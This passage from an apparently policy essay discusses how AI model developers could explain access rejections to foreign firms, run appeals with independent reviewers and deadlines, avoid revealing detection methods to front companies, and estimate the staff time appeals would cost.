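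De Mooy similarly asks for a government that restricts a model to provide a written explanation with narrow redactions for national security, a defined way to get the restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different authority. A developer could adapt this by assigning appeals to someone who took no part in the original decision and setting a deadline of, say, ten working days.

Explaining a rejection could help attackers improve their next application. A developer can limit this risk by giving the reason without revealing how it found the problem. If the developer says it couldn't confirm who owns a firm, an honest firm can send its ownership records. An attacker learns that ownership matters, which was easy to guess, but not which database or inconsistency exposed the front company. If the reason depends on classified information, a reviewer with a security clearance could hear the appeal.

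Appeals would also take less time than developers may fear. If a program refused 200 of 2,000 applicants in a year, half of those refused appealed, and each appeal took three hours, the total would be 300 hours, or about two months of one person's work. Developers would recover some of that time by learning which conditions applicants keep misunderstanding.

A developer can't overturn a government restriction on appeal. Changing that would take a law, since the executive order gives applicants no enforceable rights. But the developer could at least tell a foreign firm that the obstacle is government policy, if the law allows. Otherwise, the firm might spend months on a certification that wouldn't help.
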